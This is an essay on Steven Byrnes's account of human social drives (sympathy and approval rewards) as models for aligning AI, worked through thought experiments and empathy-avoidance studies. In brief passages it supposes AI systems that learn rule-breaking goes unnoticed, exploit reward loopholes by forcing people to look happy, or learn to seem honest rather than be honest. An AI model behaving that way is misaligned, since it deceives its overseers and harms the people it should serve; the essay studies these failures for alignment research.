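Byrnes tested this idea on distant strangers with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing there can ever affect him. In return, Omega protects 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses it. Omega comes back each day with a worse offer, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

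This should be puzzling to anyone who thinks of people as reinforcement learners. Byrnes compares himself with a laboratory AI system whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. The system breaks a small rule, nobody notices, and it gets its reward. After many such successes it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is good, and may eventually do something terrible. Why doesn't Byrnes learn the same lesson from Omega's early offers?

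His first answer was that pressing the button does hurt him personally, because thinking about the aliens suffering gives him negative reward as real as the pain of stubbing a toe. But the aliens have no faces and he has never seen one, so his inborn detectors have nothing to respond to. His brain ought to learn that these thoughts are false alarms.

In 2025 Byrnes explained this by saying that the learned predictor of people updates only when a person is present, so people learn about compassion from those around them and don't unlearn it while alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking about the aliens activates his person signal at a strength of 0.9. If his brain treated each thought without a visible person as an error and weakened the signal by a tenth, the strength would fall to about 0.31 after ten thoughts. If updates pause when nobody is there, it stays at 0.9.

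In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes wrote that this explanation was not wrong, but that he had drawn the wrong general lesson from it by coming to associate paused updates with decency. Pausing by itself produces things like phobias, since someone who panics at every spider may never learn that garden spiders are harmless. The important feature of the Omega case is that the reward responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy.

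The revision is an improvement because a pause preserves whatever the brain has learned, good or bad. If Byrnes's compassion had responded only to the sight of smiling faces, pausing its updates would have preserved that too, and he would have pressed the button on the tenth day. The pause may still help explain how compassion can extend to those he never meets.

However, Omega's offers test one man's intuitions, and some readers doubted that these are typical. One expected that at least 1% to 5% of people would go on pressing, and thought that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain more of human decency than compassion does. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without much concern for them, so sympathy can fail even when the sufferer is present. Byrnes answered that he was using human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not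 how common they are.

### Whether a reward for belief invites the pill

If the reward depends on believing that others are happy, a false belief produces as much reward as a true one. In Byrnes's account, no inborn mechanism would ever detect the deception after a mother had taken the pill.

But she has to decide before she takes the pill, like the planning agents that judge the future with their present model. To consider the offer honestly, she has to imagine her son suffering, and that thought immediately produces negative reward, as the thought of the aliens did. So the drive that would reward her after she took the pill is a reason to expect her to refuse it.

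A reader put a similar choice to Byrnes. One button makes a rabbit disappear, another makes it disappear painfully, and both give you a drug that erases the memory. You would feel the same afterward either way, but most people would surely choose the first button. Byrnes replied that people act on how good or bad an idea seems as they think about it, and that this may include predicting their own future feelings but doesn't have to.

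This answer makes an old worry more pressing. If the thought of her son suffering is painful, the mother may refuse the pill only to end that pain. To test this, suppose someone first offers her a tablet that numbs her feelings for the five minutes it takes to decide about the pill. If the pain was her only reason for refusing, she should now accept the pill. If she wants her son to be well, she still has her reason to refuse, and she might be wary of deciding anything about him while numb.

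Her protection also depends on how she encounters the choice. Taking the pill would require her to explicitly approve of her son's suffering. Parents rarely face such an explicit choice in ordinary life, and they can reach much the same result by not asking questions.

### Looking away

*Social drives 1* acknowledges that Sympathy Reward can lead people to ignore suffering. Seeing a friend in pain is unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness either by helping the friend or by no longer noticing the pain. They can think about something else, persuade themselves that the friend is fine, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, an enemy, or less than a person.

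An invented example shows how a loving parent could learn to do this. A mother asks her teenage son each evening how school went. Seven times out of ten he answers cheerfully, which gives her a reward of 2. The other three times he is miserable, which gives her −6. The average reward for asking is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, and the reward for not asking is 0, so a simple reinforcement learner would stop asking. If she can put things right in half of the bad cases, and the relief gives her a reward of 6, this adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.9 and raises the average for asking to 0.5. If real parents learn this way, they would probably look away most when they are least able to help.

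In the first case, she feels less and less like asking, without ever deciding to leave her son in misery. The desire that would have made her refuse the pill therefore never affects what she does.

Psychologists have some evidence that people avoid empathy when they can. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) reports 11 studies with 1,204 people. In the basic task, participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards with photographs of people. For one deck they only had to describe the person's appearance, and for the other they had to try to feel what the person felt. On average, participants chose the empathy deck 35% of the time.

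Participants avoided the empathy deck even when the people in the photographs were smiling. This doesn't fit the idea that they were protecting themselves from unpleasant feelings, and Sympathy Reward should if anything have drawn them to the happy faces. Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us* reports Cameron's explanation that people mostly want to avoid the mental effort. Byrnes could reply that a stranger in a photograph matters so little that the reward would be tiny and even a little effort would outweigh it. That seems reasonable, but it also means we can learn little about parents from the card task.

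A later paper by Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht, the subject of Bohn's *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*, found that people also tend to avoid compassion. Some psychologists had expected this warm concern to be easier and more pleasant than sharing someone's pain. People avoided compassion less, and found it less effortful, for those they were close to than for strangers. The reward could be larger when the other person matters more, as Byrnes's formula implies, or practice could just make it easier to imagine how a familiar person feels.

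Byrnes asks why people don't always look away from someone who is suffering. Most of the women who felt for Elaine in Batson's experiment stayed to help when they could have left. Byrnes mentions several things that could keep attention on a sufferer. Anxiety makes it hard to think about anything else, as when a parent lies awake over a child's cough without choosing to pay attention to it. People may also have separate innate drives for love and for taking an interest in others. They also like to think of themselves as compassionate, which Byrnes attributes to a different kind of reward.

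### Making others happy against their wishes

Sympathy Reward can also go wrong when people do pay attention, because it tracks only feelings. Byrnes accepts that it gives people some motive to force an unhappy friend into an experience machine or slip an antidepressant into their drink. He thinks it may have played a part in the history of lobotomies. In the example from *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a very powerful AI system with only this motive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

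The pill test can be adapted to this problem by having the child take the drug. Suppose a harmless-looking syrup would make a four-year-old blissfully content for life, but she would never learn to read, make a friend or want anything. Her parents would be right about how she felt. Sympathy Reward would favour giving her the syrup. Parents who refuse it must want something for their daughter besides good feelings, and the innate drive described so far can't have taught them to want it.

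The original pill test can't detect this, because a parent who cared only about the child's feelings would refuse the deceptive pill too. Anyone who claims that reward teaches parents to want a child to flourish has to explain both refusals.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes explains the second refusal with "Approval Reward", which people get when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. He thinks it comes from the same circuit as sympathy. The circuit responds most strongly when another person suddenly gets your attention, for instance by making eye contact or calling your name. At such moments, that person is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to feel good about you, as well as to feel good in general.

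As with sympathy, belief or imagination is enough to trigger Approval Reward. People often picture how they would look to someone they admire, and Byrnes thinks the small rewards from doing so build up into pride. A mother can feel proud of her patience at three in the morning when nobody is watching. She would be ashamed to be someone who drugs her daughter into contentment, and in Byrnes's view this sort of feeling usually outweighs sympathy when the two conflict. Approval Reward would also explain why people feel better than usual after relieving someone's suffering, even though the end of an unpleasant feeling should only bring them back to normal.

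This explanation depends on whose approval matters. Parents who grow up among admirers of harsh discipline could take pride in ignoring a child's tears. A reader of *Social drives 2* raised the related difficulty that approval can sustain the enforcement of norms, but something else must have started it. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed that social patterns first arise for non-social reasons and that approval then takes them over. If so, Approval Reward passes on whatever a community already values, and a community's care for children needs a separate explanation.

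It also makes the parent's motive harder to identify. A mother's wish to be a good mother is partly about herself. If she only wants to look like one, she could be content to neglect her daughter in secret, whereas actually being one requires that her daughter do well, or at least that the mother try to help her. Byrnes sees both outcomes as possible. He doubts that rewarding an AI system with people's approval would make it honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

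Byrnes was long unsure whether motives of this kind would survive in someone too powerful to be caught. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride can survive great differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way. He does imagine being found out whenever he is tempted to lie, which could suggest that his honesty depends on fear. But he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he has no trouble annoying people by disagreeing with them in public.

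Parents of infants are a natural test of this, although Byrnes doesn't discuss them. A parent alone with a baby has almost complete power over someone who can't report anything. Most babies still get reasonable care, which suggests that parents' motives don't depend on a real chance of being caught. But some parents neglect or hurt babies in private, and the good behaviour of the rest could come from sympathy, pride, habit or a combination.

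The balance between the two rewards also matters. People with no Sympathy Reward would be indifferent to suffering, and people with an overwhelming amount would force bliss on everyone. Byrnes infers that some range in between must work, but he doesn't know where it lies or how to find it for an AI system.

### The dilemma about updating

Even when rewards are well balanced, the question remains of how long they should keep shaping what a person or an AI system wants. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and finds both options hard to accept.

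If reward keeps updating desires, it can draw them towards loopholes in the reward. Sympathy Reward has an obvious loophole because it responds to how others seem to feel. A boy who notices that his sadness upsets his mother may start to hide it, and she then learns from her reward to value the conversations in which he hides it best. A child can also exaggerate misery to get a later bedtime. An AI system could exploit such flaws much more thoroughly, for example by forcing people to look happy.

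If updating stops, desires stay attached to concepts that may go out of date. Suppose a religious father learned to want a good life for his daughter, and his idea of a good life includes going to church. At 20 she loses her faith and is happier for it. If his drives are still shaping what he wants, he can think about her new life, notice how he feels about her happiness and gradually revise his idea of what is good for her. If his desires were fixed when she was six, he may keep trying to bring her back to church for her own good.

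An AI system without human social instincts could be worse off than this father, because it would have only the concept of "flourishing" to guide it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that people keep consulting those instincts when they judge whether an unfamiliar future counts as flourishing, which makes the concept seem more reliable than it is. One reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases, using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes agreed that current models are basically fine in this respect, but he expects later systems to depend less on imitating people.

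In 2026 Byrnes mostly favored continued updating, since people already live that way. He also hopes that an AI system with good values would look ahead and protect the values most important to it.
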